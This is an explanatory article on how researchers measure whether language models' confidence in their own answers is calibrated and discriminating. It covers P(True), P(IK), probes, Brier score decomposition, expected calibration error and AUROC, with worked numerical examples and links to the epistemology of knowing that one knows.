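# Calibration and discrimination in language models' predictions of their own correctness

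## What it means for a model to predict its own correctness

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, including answers to questions. Its wrong answers often read just as well as its right ones, so it would help to know how likely each answer is to be right. A correctness prediction is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates this likelihood. For example, a model makes one when it names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds that it is 95% sure. The term also applies when the model writes only "Canberra" and a researcher works out the 0.95 from its internal computations.

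A model's predictions of its own correctness can have two good qualities, calibration and discrimination, and they can have either without the other. Calibrated predictions match the model's success rate, so that answers marked 0.8 are right about eight times in ten. Predictions that discriminate tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Both qualities matter to anyone deciding when to rely on a model. They also bear on an older question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, about what it takes to know that you know something.

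### Ways of obtaining a correctness prediction

Most of the methods depend on how a language model generates text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the question of who directed *Fight Club*, where the first draw might give "David" and the second "Fincher". The model therefore computes token probabilities for every answer, whether or not anyone asks for them, and the same question can get different answers on different runs.

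The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, and it writes, say, "75%". This requires only the model's text, so it works even for a model that people can reach only through a chat window. But the number is also sampled text, so it can change from one run to the next, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities behind the answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this explicit confidence and contrast it with implicit confidence, which researchers infer from signals the model did not put into words. They compare inferring implicit confidence to experiments in which psychologists judge a rat's confidence in a choice by how long it will wait for its food.

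One implicit signal is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, this is the probability of the letter it picks. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right but would split the probability between them. A low probability for one wording does not necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the fact.

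Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic obtained correctness predictions by asking the model a second question. After the model answers, a new prompt repeats the original question, presents the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and offers two options, true and false. The correctness prediction is the probability that the model assigns to the "True" option, which they call P(True). In one variant, the prompt also lists several other answers that the model gave to the same question, for comparison. Nothing in the prompt identifies the proposed answer as the model's own, so P(True) is, on its face, a judgment about whether the answer is right and only indirectly a judgment about the model.

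Without using the text a model writes, researchers can also predict whether it will get a question right. They train a small classifier, usually called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers the network computes while it processes the question. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) combines a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with fine-tuning, which trains the model itself further.

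Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each question, they drew 30 answers from the model and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data got 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which pushes the prediction toward two thirds. They added an extra output to the network, trained it on these labels, and read its value at the last token of the question. This method is close to a probe, but not strictly one, because they retrained the whole model along with the new output. Unlike P(True), P(IK) is predicted before there is any answer to inspect, and its labels come from one particular model's record of right and wrong answers.

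Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 runs has a confidence of around 0.95 in that answer, while one that names him 40 times, and splits the rest between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, has a confidence of around 0.4. A cruder approach is to ask the model for a yes-or-no judgment. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes one in which the model answers a question and then, in a separate conversation, judges whether it can answer that question correctly. Using a separate conversation is meant to keep the first answer from influencing the self-assessment.

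These methods may disagree. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, warn that stated numbers and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. The phrase "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain it. When a probe makes the prediction, it is also unclear whether the prediction is the model's own. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about whether the answer will be right, but not that the model uses this information. van Duijn and colleagues note that a model may represent the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it.

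### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated. Calibration requires that, for every probability x she uses, it rains on a share x of the days to which she gives that probability. She uses only 30%, and it rains on 30% of those days. But her forecasts have no discrimination, because they give rainy days and dry days the same probability, so they don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

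Now suppose a second forecaster announces 60% on the morning of every day that turns out rainy and 50% on every day that stays dry. His discrimination is perfect but his calibration is poor, since it rains on all of his 60% days and none of his 50% days. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct his forecasts by reading 60% as 100% and 50% as 0%. Reinterpreting the first forecaster's numbers this way would not help, because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

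Most real predictors fall somewhere in between. Suppose it rains on 50% of days in the wet half of the town's year and 10% of days in the dry half. A third forecaster knows only the calendar, so he forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day in the wet half and 10% every day in the dry half. He is calibrated. His forecasts also have resolution, which means that how often it rains differs between the groups of days he gives different forecasts (50% and 10%, against 30% overall). He discriminates to some degree, since a rainy day is more likely than a day without rain to have had the higher forecast. But he lacks per-case discrimination, the ability to separate cases within the same group, because he gives the same forecast for every day in the same half of the year.

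The same applies to correctness predictions, with right answers in place of rainy days. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly (its base rate) and assigns 0.7 to every answer is like the first forecaster. A model that assigns 0.9 to every geography answer and 0.5 to every chemistry answer, and is right at those rates, is like the forecaster with the calendar, because its predictions don't separate right answers from wrong ones within each subject. For models, per-case discrimination means separating right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same topic and apparent difficulty.

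Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not a single one. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to one answer and the answer is right, that doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated. Discrimination depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving a set of calibrated predictions would make them too low but leave discrimination unchanged. Psychologists such as Steyvers and Peters call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. The Brier score, which comes from meteorology, rewards both calibration and resolution.

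### Credence, second-order knowledge and the KK principle

Philosophers call a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. In an example from Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, someone believes both that she will go to the gym later and that the sun will rise tomorrow, with a credence of about 0.8 in the first and very nearly 1 in the second. An older tradition defined credence by betting. Under that definition, someone who would pay at most 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Jackson reports that this definition has become less popular, partly because of an imagined Zen monk who has firm views about which mountain stands in front of him but has no preferences, and so would not bet.

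A correctness prediction looks like a credence in the proposition "this answer is right", but whether it is one remains an open question. Keeling and Street argue that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual techniques may fail to measure credences even if models have them. One worry they discuss, from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, is that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Measuring calibration and discrimination doesn't require settling the question, but it is harder to set aside when asking what a model knows, because on most accounts knowing something requires believing it.

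Second-order knowledge is knowing that one knows something. People seem to have first-order knowledge without it fairly often. For example, someone at a pub quiz writes down "Canberra", which she learned at school, but is convinced that she is guessing. Plausibly, she knows the capital of Australia without knowing that she does. Second-order knowledge also requires more than being rightly confident that one's answer is correct, because answers can be correct by luck. Kadavath and colleagues relay an example from the researcher Owain Evans in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If the model picks numbers at random, it will succeed about three times in four. A correctness prediction of 0.75 would then be accurate but have little to do with knowledge.

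In its simplest form, the KK principle is the claim that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, prefer a weaker version, that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. They reason that if knowledge requires belief, the simple form implies that everyone who knows something already believes that they know it, which seems too strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects this dispute to the one between internalists and externalists. Internalists, who hold that people can tell by reflection whether their beliefs have what knowledge requires beyond truth, tend to accept the principle. Externalists tend to reject it because they hold that whether a belief meets those requirements may depend on facts outside the person's view, such as whether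 the process that produced the belief is reliable.

If the KK principle is true, a system that knows an answer is also in a position to know that it knows it, and a system that could never know this would give us some reason to doubt that it knows the answer. If the principle is false, knowing that one knows requires meeting further conditions, which a theory of such knowledge has to specify.

### The claim that models know what they know

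The idea that calibration reveals self-knowledge in language models goes back to "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", by Kadavath and colleagues. Their larger concern was honesty. An AI system must recognize what it does and does not know to report faithfully how sure it is, and they started with calibration. They argued that a model "must know something about what it knows" if it gives calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" They worked up to such questions in stages, from multiple choice to true-or-false judgments on answers that people had supplied, then to the model's own answers, and finally to P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. The results were good enough to support the "mostly" in the title.

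Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 probability of being correct to some questions and 0.2 to others, then gets 90% of the first group and 20% of the second right. That result is hard to explain unless the probabilities carry information about which questions the model can answer. Later papers have often treated this point as established. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists the 2022 findings among the known forms of self-knowledge in models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that models can learn the limits of their knowledge, at least to some extent, but leaves open whether they do this by introspection. A model might have one mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar and a separate one that retrieves facts about it. It could then answer questions about its own knowledge without examining the retrieval.

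A model that has learned to predict its own successes may only have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about their own work. They tried to separate the two explanations by comparing models trained on different text, but said this addressed the concern only in part. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) makes the same objection much more strongly.

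The forecaster who says 30% every day exposes a different weakness in the inference. The inference was persuasive because the two groups of questions had very different success rates, but calibration doesn't require two such groups. A model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is calibrated. One could say that it knows how much it knows, but that falls well short of knowing whether it knows any particular answer.

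It is unclear whether a system needs calibration, resolution, or per-case discrimination to know that it knows something. A model might assign 0.95 to its answers about European capitals and 0.3 to its answers about minor-league baseball, and be right at those rates. This model has calibration and resolution, but it could not pick out the one capital in twenty that it gets wrong. Suppose it answers "Lisbon" for Portugal, at 0.95. One reason to say it knows that it knows this is that people's confidence in such matters often rests on nothing finer than "I'm good at capitals". A reason to deny it is that the model would have assigned the same 0.95 to a capital it got wrong.

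## Splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a prediction and the outcome. For correctness predictions, the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A prediction of 0.7 gives a squared difference of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that assigns 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one scores 0, and a model that does the reverse scores 1.

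Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Forecasters at the time could sometimes get better marks by forecasting something other than what they expected, and his score was meant to remove this temptation. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice those most researchers report today.

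Without squaring, the score would reward overly extreme predictions. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. If the penalty were the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, it would average 0.42 for predicting 0.7 but only 0.30 for predicting 1. With squared differences, the average penalty is 0.21 for predicting 0.7 and still 0.30 for predicting 1, and no other prediction does better than 0.7. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, rejects the unsquared score as a measure of credences because it would push them toward 0 or 1.

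### Deriving the decomposition

A Brier score can be poor because the predicted probabilities don't match the share of correct answers in each group they are assigned to, or because the groups mix right and wrong answers. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate these two causes. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes the original derivation as lengthy, but the result can be derived with school algebra.

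We first group the answers by stated confidence, so that all the answers at 0.9 go in one group, all those at 0.8 in another, and so on. There are $N$ answers in total. Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, all with confidence $p_k$, and a share $s_k$ of them are right. The base rate is $b$.

Now take a single answer in group $k$ and write $y$ for its outcome, 1 or 0. The error $p_k - y$ is the gap between the stated confidence and the group's success rate, plus the gap between that success rate and the outcome:

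$$p_k - y = (p_k - s_k) + (s_k - y)$$

Squaring both sides gives three terms:

$$(p_k - y)^2 = (p_k - s_k)^2 + 2(p_k - s_k)(s_k - y) + (s_k - y)^2$$

We then average each term over the group. The first term is the same for every answer, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The second averages to zero because the outcomes in the group average $s_k$. For the third, a share $s_k$ of the answers are right and contribute $(1 - s_k)^2$ each, and the rest are wrong and contribute $s_k^2$ each, so the average is $s_k(1 - s_k)^2 + (1 - s_k)s_k^2 = s_k(1 - s_k)$.

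The Brier score $B$ for the whole set is the average over the groups, weighted by their sizes:

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - s_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,s_k(1 - s_k)$$

The first sum, the calibration term, is zero if every group's success rate equals its stated confidence and positive otherwise. The second sum is the refinement. Since $s_k(1 - s_k)$ is 0.25 when half the answers in a group are right and 0 when all or none are, refinement is low when each group's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Stated confidence affects refinement only by determining how answers are grouped.

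The meteorologist Frederick Sanders had published this two-part form in 1963. Murphy's contribution was to split the second part again, by comparing each group's success rate with the base rate. Resolution is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k - b)^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,s_k^2 - b^2$$

The second expression follows because the group success rates, weighted by group size, average $b$. For the same reason, refinement equals $b - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} s_k^2$. Adding refinement to resolution makes the sums of squares cancel and leaves $b - b^2$, or $b(1 - b)$, which Murphy called uncertainty. Refinement is therefore uncertainty minus resolution, and the three-part form is:

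$$B = \text{calibration term} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is also the Brier score of a predictor that assigns the base rate to every answer. Brier noted that this is the best score a constant forecast can get. In his example it rained on three days out of ten, and forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, or 0.21 on the modern one.

Siegert shows that all three terms can be expressed using Brier scores. The calibration term is how much the Brier score falls when each stated confidence is replaced with its group's success rate. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score of these corrected predictions is than that of a constant prediction of the base rate. Uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant prediction.

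Brier scores can mislead when people compare predictors on different sets of cases, because the uncertainty term depends only on the base rate. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who estimate the probability that patients have a disease. The first scores 0.13 and the second 0.23, so the first seems better. But only 10% of the first doctor's patients have the disease, against 45% of the second's, so the uncertainty is 0.09 for the first and 0.2475 for the second. These are the scores each doctor would have got by always forecasting the base rate, so the first did worse than a constant forecast and the second did slightly better.

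Brier scores can also mislead when comparing two language models, even on the same questions, because the models get different numbers right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always predicts 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475 and no resolution. Another model is right half the time, assigns 0.9 to half its answers and 0.1 to the other half, and is calibrated at both levels. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.09, although its predictions are much more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

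### Three predictors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The uncertainty term of the Brier score is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever confidence the model assigns to its answers.

Predictor A assigns 0.7 to every answer, so all the answers form one group. That group's success rate is 0.7, so the calibration term and the resolution are both zero. The Brier score is 0.21.

Predictor B assigns 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 are right. In both groups the success rate matches the stated confidence, so the calibration term is again zero. Each rate is 0.2 away from the base rate, which makes the resolution 0.04 and the Brier score 0.17. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same score. The 45 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.45, the five wrong ones contribute 4.05, and the 50 answers at 0.5 contribute 12.5, for a total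 of 17 over 100 answers.

Predictor C assigns 1.00 to all 70 right answers and 0.99 to all 30 wrong ones. The right answers add no calibration error. The wrong ones have a stated confidence of 0.99 and a success rate of zero, so the calibration term is 0.3 × 0.99², or about 0.294. The resolution is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which equals the uncertainty and is the highest value possible. The resolution and uncertainty cancel, leaving a Brier score of about 0.294.

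| Predictor | Calibration term | Resolution | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 0.9 on half, 0.5 on half | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C: 1.00 if right, 0.99 if wrong | 0.294 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.294 |

C has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is easy to correct, like the forecaster who said 60% before every rainy day and 50% before every dry one. Yates likewise argues that investors should prefer a stock analyst with perfect resolution to one with perfect calibration, even if they have to do the opposite of what his forecasts imply.

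This kind of correction works for any forecaster whose success rates are known. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) prove that replacing each forecast with the success rate among the cases that received it removes the calibration error without changing the refinement. They also extend the Brier score's two-part split to every strictly proper score, meaning one for which a forecaster's only best strategy is to report the probability they believe. They call a forecaster who gives the base rate every day "well-calibrated but clearly useless" once the base rate is known.

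Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of skill. Foster and Hart (2022) argue against using calibration to identify experts at all, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score, which also includes refinement.

Some evidence from people suggests that the two terms are affected by different things. Yates describes an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff trained people to judge how likely their answers to factual questions were to be right. Feedback generally improved calibration but left resolution about the same. Yates suggests that this may be partly because the participants got little help in interpreting their resolution scores. But he doubts that feedback alone could improve resolution much, because that requires using different information, or using the same information differently. Similarly,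 Sanders found that weather forecasts were worse four days ahead than one day ahead mostly because they had less resolution.

### What resolution measures

For a calibrated predictor, resolution is simply the variance of its predictions. Calibration means that $p_k = s_k$ in every group, so the predictions average $b$, and the resolution formula becomes:

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - b)^2$$

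This is the definition of variance. Predictor B's values of 0.9 and 0.5 are each 0.2 from their average of 0.7, so their variance is 0.04, the same as B's resolution. If a calibrated predictor always gives the same number, its predictions have no variance, so it has no resolution. At the other extreme, a calibrated predictor that uses only 0 and 1 must be right every time.

The spread of a predictor's predictions doesn't show its resolution unless the predictor is calibrated. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin for each of the 100 answers and assigns 0.9 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If both groups are 70% right, its predictions vary exactly as much as B's, but it has no resolution. The variation adds calibration error instead, which raises the Brier score to 0.25, worse than A's. Making a model use a wider range of numbers is therefore not enough to improve its resolution.

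Resolution also differs from discrimination because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that assigns 0 to everything true and 1 to everything false. Its resolution is as high as possible because each group contains only true or only false cases, but its calibration term is 1. Its discrimination, as defined here, is the worst possible because every wrong answer gets higher confidence than every right one. Its AUROC, which depends on the order of the predictions, would be 0. Resolution also depends only on the success rates of the confidence groups, so it doesn't reflect differences between questions given the same confidence.

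Yates considers people who answer a question, such as whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and then judge how likely their answer is to be right. With perfect resolution, they would never give the same confidence to a right answer and a wrong one. Yates finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do this without knowing the right answers. This view is plausible with two options, because someone who can tell that "Panama" is wrong can switch to "Suez". It is less plausible for open questions, because a model could assign low confidence to every date it makes up without being able to produce the right date.

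The names of these quantities vary between fields, and some are misleading. Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", although it measures error and zero is the best value. Philosophers call a process reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, and Dunn explains that they usually measure this by the share of the resulting beliefs that are true (the truth ratio), so higher is better. Predictor A has a perfect "reliability" of 0 in Murphy's sense, while the process that produced the answers has a truth ratio of 0.7. Sanders used "resolution" for what is called refinement here, where lower is better. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses "discrimination" for Murphy's resolution term.

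### Binning and expected calibration error

The derivation assumed that many answers share each confidence value. That is often true of stated confidence, since models tend to write round numbers, but a probe might produce 0.8137 only once. If every answer has its own value, each group contains one answer, so its success rate is 0 or 1. Refinement is then zero and resolution equals uncertainty, so even random numbers would seem to have perfect resolution.

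Researchers usually deal with this by binning, or grouping nearby values, such as those from 0.8 to 0.9. They use the average confidence in each bin as $p_k$. The three terms then add up to the Brier score of these averages, which generally differs from the score of the original predictions. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two more terms make up the difference. One adds the variance of the predictions within each bin, and the other subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes.

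Predictor C shows that the binned terms can be inaccurate even when their total is close to the true Brier score. With ten equal bins, C's two confidence levels, 1.00 and 0.99, fall in the same bin, which has an average confidence of 0.997 and a success rate of 0.7. The binned calibration term is 0.297², or about 0.088, and the binned resolution is zero. With the uncertainty term, they give a total of about 0.298, close to the true Brier score of 0.294. But the binned terms make C look like an overconfident version of A, even though C separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

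The mismatch can be large with few bins. In forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three terms together exceeded the Brier score by up to 25%. With ten bins, the mismatch is often minor. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, reports a mismatch of about 0.002 or less with ten bins and 350 predictions per agent.

Narrower bins reduce this mismatch but contain fewer answers, so their success rates are noisier. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.7 to answers that have a 70% chance of being right. In a bin of ten such answers, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between confidence and success rate. With a thousand answers, the average gap is about 0.01. The calibration term squares these gaps, so they cannot cancel out across bins. As a result, even a perfectly calibrated predictor appears to have some calibration error.

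Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, find that the usual estimates overstate the calibration term and understate uncertainty, while their estimate of resolution can be too high or too low. They offer a less biased version but show that no completely unbiased decomposition exists. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* identifies a related problem. The usual method overestimates how much recalibration would help, because it computes the corrected predictions from the same outcomes it uses to score them.

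The calibration and resolution terms also depend on the choice of correction. Siegert analyzed 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one. When he used five bins, the calibration term was about 0.022 and the resolution was 0.125. When he fitted a smooth curve instead, they were 0.010 and 0.113.

Papers on language models more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE, than the calibration term. ECE uses the same bins but averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones:

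$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|p_k - s_k|$$

*Beyond Confidence* (2026), which applies both measures to models' self-assessments, calls ECE the "mean absolute analog" of the calibration term. ECE is easier to interpret, since 0.1 means that confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. But it is less sensitive to a few large gaps. If every bin has a gap of 0.1, ECE is 0.1 and the calibration term is 0.01. If a fifth of the answers are in bins with a gap of 0.5 and the rest have no gap, ECE is still 0.1 but the calibration term is 0.05. ECE also cannot replace the calibration term in Murphy's identity, because subtracting resolution from ECE and adding uncertainty does not give the Brier score.

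Both measures can miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a model assigns 0.61 to 50 answers, of which 20 are right, and 0.69 to another 50, of which 45 are right. It is overconfident by 0.21 on the first group and underconfident by 0.21 on the second. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average confidence and the success rate would both be 0.65, so the ECE would be zero.

Small samples bias ECE upward, as they do the calibration term. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that this bias is larger for better-calibrated models and smaller samples. When each bin held the same number of predictions, four or fewer bins worked best for perfectly calibrated models. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive limits on the bias, and the number of bins that minimizes it, for both equal-width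 bins and bins with equal numbers of predictions. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by learning a correction from one set of data and testing it on another, so a poor correction can only lower the estimated error.

A recent experiment shows why ECE should not be reported alone. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several sources of confidence in small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. One was the model's own choice among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", converted to probabilities, and another was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, the labels had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070, with 15 bins), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier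 score (0.147 against 0.171).

Much like predictor A, the labels had a low ECE because they stayed near the base rate. The number of bins also affected the comparison. With 15 bins, a probe of the models' activations had an ECE of 0.050, clearly worse than the labels. With 10 bins, the same predictions and answers gave the probe an ECE of 0.034, against 0.033 for the labels.

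## Measuring whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Resolution and ECE both depend on how researchers group answers by confidence. AUROC, a widely used measure of discrimination, needs no groups because it compares answers in pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a predictor scores 1 only if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

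For $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, the formula compares each right answer $i$ with each wrong answer $j$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{W} s(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the two confidences, and $s$ is 1 if $c_i$ is higher, ½ if they are equal and 0 if $c_i$ is lower.

Predictors A, B and C from the previous section each rated 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A assigned 0.7 to everything, so every pair is a tie and A's AUROC is 0.5. C assigned 1.00 to the right answers and 0.99 to the wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. B assigned 0.9 to 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and 0.5 to 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs and the lower confidence in 25 × 5 = 125. The other 850 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 425.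 B's AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74.

The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Fleming and Lau (2014) explain how to draw this curve in *How to measure metacognition*. Each confidence level is used in turn as a cutoff. The hit rate is the share of right answers at or above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers at or above it. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cutoff and joins the points. For B, a cutoff of 0.9 gives a hit rate of 45/70, or 0.64, and a false-alarm rate of 5/30, or 0.17. A cutoff of 0.5 includes every answer, so both rates are 1. The area under the line from (0, 0) through (0.17, 0.64) to (1, 1) is again 0.74.

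### What rescaling can and cannot change

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any change that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. To prove this, let $f$ be a strictly increasing function, meaning that $f(x) > f(y)$ whenever $x > y$. Replacing every confidence $c_i$ with $f(c_i)$ keeps the higher of any two confidences higher and keeps equal confidences equal. Each pair therefore contributes the same 1, ½ or 0 as before, and the average over all pairs is the same.

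Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident models, is a function of this kind. It takes the logarithm of the odds, divides it by a positive constant $T$, called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Likewise, 0.99 becomes about 0.91. If the model is right on 75% of the answers it marked 0.9 and 91% of those it marked 0.99, the new confidences are calibrated. The answers are still ranked in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling can therefore fix calibration, but it can't improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

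The proof covers methods that rescale a single number, such as P(True). For multiple-choice questions, the temperature can instead apply to the probabilities of all the options together, which can change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns 0.51 and 0.49 to the two leading options on one question, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to the options on another. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and divides by the total. This raises the top probability from 0.51 to 0.52 on the first question and from 0.4 to 0.57 on the second, so the second question now ranks higher.

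Rounding can also change AUROC, because it creates ties. Rounding C's numbers to one decimal place turns both 1.00 and 0.99 into 1.0, which lowers its AUROC from 1 to 0.5. A model that has only a few confidence levels available, or uses only a few, may therefore have a lower AUROC than its underlying information would allow.

Because AUROC ignores scale, it is useful for comparing methods that produce different kinds of numbers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence is often too high or too low overall, and agreement can take only a few values when there are few samples. These problems would distort ECE and the Brier score, so the paper uses AUROC. However, AUROC cannot detect overconfidence, so C gets a perfect score even though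 it assigns 0.99 to every wrong answer.

### AUROC and resolution

Resolution doesn't depend on whether the right answers get the higher or the lower confidence. A predictor that assigns 0.1 to every right answer and 0.9 to every wrong one therefore has the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0. Replacing each confidence value with the fraction of answers given that value that were right turns 0.1 into 1 and 0.9 into 0, which raises AUROC from 0 to 1. This correction reverses the order of the answers, so the proof above does not apply to it.

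A calibrated predictor cannot be backwards like this, because the answers it assigns higher probabilities are right more often. But resolution and AUROC can disagree about which of two calibrated predictors is better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. Predictor D assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to 20 of the answers and 0.5 to the rest. Predictor E never assigns 0 or 1, but gives one probability to half of the answers and a different probability to the other half.

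| Predictor | Confidence assigned | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 on 10 answers, 0 on 10, 0.5 on 80 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| E | 0.7 on 50 answers, 0.3 on 50 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

D has 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 of them, and the other 1,600 are ties. Counting each tie as half, D scores 1,700 / 2,500. For E, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,225 pairs and the lower in 225, and 1,050 are ties, so E scores 1,750 / 2,500.

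The disagreement arises because the two measures treat large differences in confidence differently. Draw two answers at random, with replacement, and call their confidences $p$ and $q$, where $p$ is the higher. If the predictor is calibrated, the chance that the first answer is right and the second wrong is $p(1-q)$, and the chance of the reverse is $q(1-p)$. The first exceeds the second by exactly $p - q$. Averaging over all such draws, and dividing by the chance $2b(1-b)$ that one answer is right and the other wrong, gives:

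$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{average of } |p-q|}{4b(1-b)}$$

For a calibrated predictor, resolution is the variance of its predictions, which equals half the average of $(p-q)^2$. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, such as those between D's certain answers and the rest, while AUROC depends on $|p-q|$. D would suit someone who needs ten answers that are sure to be right, and E would suit someone who has to guess which of two answers is right.

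### Correcting for skill at the task

AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task. Fleming and Lau describe someone who answers two-choice questions by chance. Half the answers are right by luck, so even a person with excellent self-knowledge couldn't tell which ones. With more skill, mistakes come mostly from borderline cases, which are easier to recognize as doubtful. AUROC therefore tends to rise with skill even if the person is no better at using the evidence to judge their answers.

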